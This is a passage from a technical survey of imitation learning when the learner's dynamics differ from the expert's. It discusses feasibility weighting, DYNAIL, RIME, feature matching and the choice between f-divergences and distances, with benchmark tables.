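The results show how much a poor feasibility estimate can hurt the learner's performance. In one experiment, the learner was a two-legged walker with very high foot friction. It had 100 demonstrations from walkers with fairly high friction and 1,000 from walkers with low friction. Cao and colleagues chose this mixture so that imitating every demonstration would fail.

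| Method on the high-friction walker | Return |
|---|---|
| SAIL, which follows demonstrated state sequences closely | 19 |
| Feasibility weights from an inverse dynamics model | 227 |
| GAIL without feasibility weights | 261 |
| Feasibility weights from a tracking policy | 3,144 |

The demonstrations were the same in every row, so the inverse dynamics model gave no benefit here, while the tracking policy turned failure into success. The gain was smaller on the other bodies. HalfCheetah scored 2,831 with the tracking policy and 2,594 with the inverse dynamics model, but Cao and colleagues did not find the difference statistically significant over five runs.

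The formula can overstate feasibility when the demonstrations come from a single expert with a different body. Because C is the best score in the set, the most feasible demonstration always gets a weight of 1, even if the learner cannot follow any of them. With γ_f = 0.9, the value used in all the experiments, the steps after the fiftieth have only about 0.5% of the total weight, so a demonstration that becomes impossible late can look entirely feasible.

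### Correcting the reward for changed dynamics

Other methods keep all the demonstrations and account for the dynamics directly. DYNAIL, by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, adds a term to AIRL's reward. With T_E for the expert's dynamics and T_L for the learner's, the reward is

$$\log D(s,a) - \log(1-D(s,a)) + \eta\,\Phi, \qquad \Phi = \log\frac{T_E(s'\mid s,a)}{T_L(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

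The first part is the reverse KL signal for state-action pairs. The second part, Φ, is low when the learner's next state would have been unlikely under the expert's dynamics after the same state and action. DYNAIL estimates Φ with two classifiers that distinguish expert data from learner data. One takes the state, action and next state, and the other takes only the state and action. Subtracting the second classifier's logit from the first's leaves the difference due to the dynamics.

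The correction makes the learner prefer actions that affect both bodies in the same way. That can help a robot with a broken leg, because it discourages the robot from relying on that leg. But the robot whose motors respond half as strongly has to double its commands to reproduce the expert's states. Φ penalises all of these doubled commands because they would have moved the expert twice as far. The first part of the reward also penalises them, because the expert never issued them.

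DYNAIL's theory assumes that any step possible for the learner is also possible for the expert after the same action. In a deterministic simulator, each action leads to a single next state, so if the two bodies respond differently at all, the assumption fails and the exact Φ is −∞. The trained classifiers return finite values, so the penalty depends partly on how well they fit, as with clipped logits under reverse KL. The main theorem bounds the divergence from the expert when the learned policy runs in the expert's dynamics, not in the learner's.

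Liu and colleagues gave DYNAIL 40 expert trajectories from a healthy ant and tested it on learners with zero, one or two crippled legs, over 20 trials. All the methods did well on the healthy ant, and DYNAIL's lead grew with the number of crippled legs. Liu and colleagues report these results as learning curves, not as a table of returns. DYNAIL reduces to AIRL, one of the baselines, when Φ is zero, so the comparison between them suggests that correcting for the dynamics can help without changing the nominal divergence.

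They also tested GWIL, which uses the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. This compares the distances between the expert's states with the distances between the learner's states, so the two agents need not share coordinates. GWIL also fell behind DYNAIL on the crippled ants. It would not help the learner find where to stop in the line example, because the expert and the learner each stand still and the distances within each behaviour are zero wherever the learner stops.

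### Training under several dynamics

*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents RIME, which trains one policy to work over a range of dynamics. RIME samples a few settings, such as 50% and 150% of normal gravity, trains the learner in all of them, and requires demonstrations from a separate expert in each. This avoids much of the support problem, because each expert's states are reachable in at least one of the environments where the learner trains.

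RIME's stated objective compares action choices rather than state distributions, using the JS divergence between the learner's distribution over actions and each expert's in every state the learner visits. Chae and colleagues justify this by saying that a policy cannot be recovered from its state-action distribution averaged over several dynamics. This argument appears to be mistaken. In every environment, the time spent taking an action in a state is the total time in that state multiplied by the policy's probability of choosing the action. That probability is the same in every environment, so dividing the average time spent taking the action in the state by the average time in the state recovers it. The real obstacle is that a single policy usually cannot match several different experts at once.

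The algorithm also differs from the objective. To compare actions in the learner's states using the expert's data, Chae and colleagues would have to reweight each expert sample by the ratio of the time the learner spends in that state to the time the expert spends there. They set this ratio to 1 because estimating it made almost no difference in most tasks. Each discriminator then compares state-action distributions again, as in GAIL. In each state, the policy trains on the lowest of its rewards from the different experts.

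The closest baseline, OMME, uses the same discriminators but selects the worst-matching expert once per environment instead of at each step. The table gives the mean and lowest returns for test gravities between 50% and 150% of normal, after training at only those two extremes.

| Body | RIME, mean / lowest | OMME, mean / lowest | One GAIL discriminator for all experts, mean / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
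| Hopper | 2,887 / 2,332 | 2,020 / 1,354 | 1,798 / 959 |
| Walker | 4,577 / 4,261 | 4,467 / 3,869 | 3,287 / 1,257 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 / 3,712 | 3,854 / 3,353 | 3,689 / 2,998 |
| Ant | 4,402 / 3,910 | 3,788 / 2,715 | 3,614 / 2,857 |

All three methods start from JS, so the differences come from how they combine the experts. On Hopper, selecting the expert at each step raises the mean by 43% over OMME. With a third expert at normal gravity, the advantage shrinks to about 10%. RIME is therefore a way to handle variation in gravity or mass when experts are available at several settings. It doesn't help a designer who has only one expert, whose body can't be run again.

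### Matching chosen features

A designer can also match the distribution of a coarse feature φ(s), such as the room the robot is in, instead of the distribution of the full state s. Merging states in this way never increases an f-divergence, and it can make an impossible target achievable.

In the two-room example, suppose the feature records whether the agent is in A, in B or in transit. The stairs and the ramp both count as transit, so the expert spends 40% of its time in A, 40% in B and 20% in transit. A learner that takes the ramp to B in 60% of episodes matches these shares exactly, so every f-divergence is zero and the choice among them no longer affects the best policy.

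If the true reward depends only on the feature, a learner that matches the feature's distribution earns the same average reward as the expert. Matching does not constrain anything the feature omits, so that behavior depends on chance or on other parts of the training. In the example, matching gives the learner no reason to prefer a safe ramp to one with forklifts, or to keep moving while in transit. On the line, a feature that records only whether the agent is beyond 5 makes every stopping point above 5 a perfect match, including the edge of the cliff.

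Matching only the average of a feature is weaker still. Liu and colleagues mention that early inverse reinforcement learning matched such averages, which is enough if the reward is a weighted sum of the features. But suppose the feature is the car's sideways position at the tree, with −1 on the left, +1 on the right and 0 at the trunk. The expert passes on each side equally often, so its average is 0, and a learner that drives into the trunk every time has the same average. Matching the feature's whole distribution rules this out.

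### What f-divergences can do without a distance

The best argument for staying with an f-divergence is that it requires no distance between states. A distance that combines different quantities, such as position and speed, depends on their units. Suppose the expert is at 10 metres moving at 2 metres per second, and the learner can be either at 7 metres moving at 1 metre per second or at 5 metres moving at 2. Adding the gaps in position and speed gives 4 for the first option and 5 for the second, so the first is closer. If the designer records speed in kilometres per hour, the first total becomes 6.6 and the second option is closer. Changing the units does not change density ratios, so it does not change any f-divergence.

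A distance also helps less when the overlap is large. If the expert spends 95% of its time in states the learner can reach and the learner can produce q, then for any state reward between 0 and 1, the learner's average reward is within 0.05 of the expert's. A better distance could reduce the shortfall by at most 0.05. When the learner cannot avoid states the expert never visits, a bounded divergence such as JS stays finite, and reverse KL with a floor can work well if the learner passes through those states quickly, as in the diagonal gridworld.

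When the two distributions don't overlap, a designer can still use an f-divergence by adding noise to both. On the line, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, both KL directions become (10 − x)²/(2σ²) and select 7, as the Wasserstein distance does. JS also selects 7, but with σ = 1 its value at x = 0 is within a millionth of its maximum, so a learner that starts there gets almost no signal. Adding noise reintroduces a distance, because σ determines which states count as close, and that distance would lead the learner to the same wrong side of the wall.
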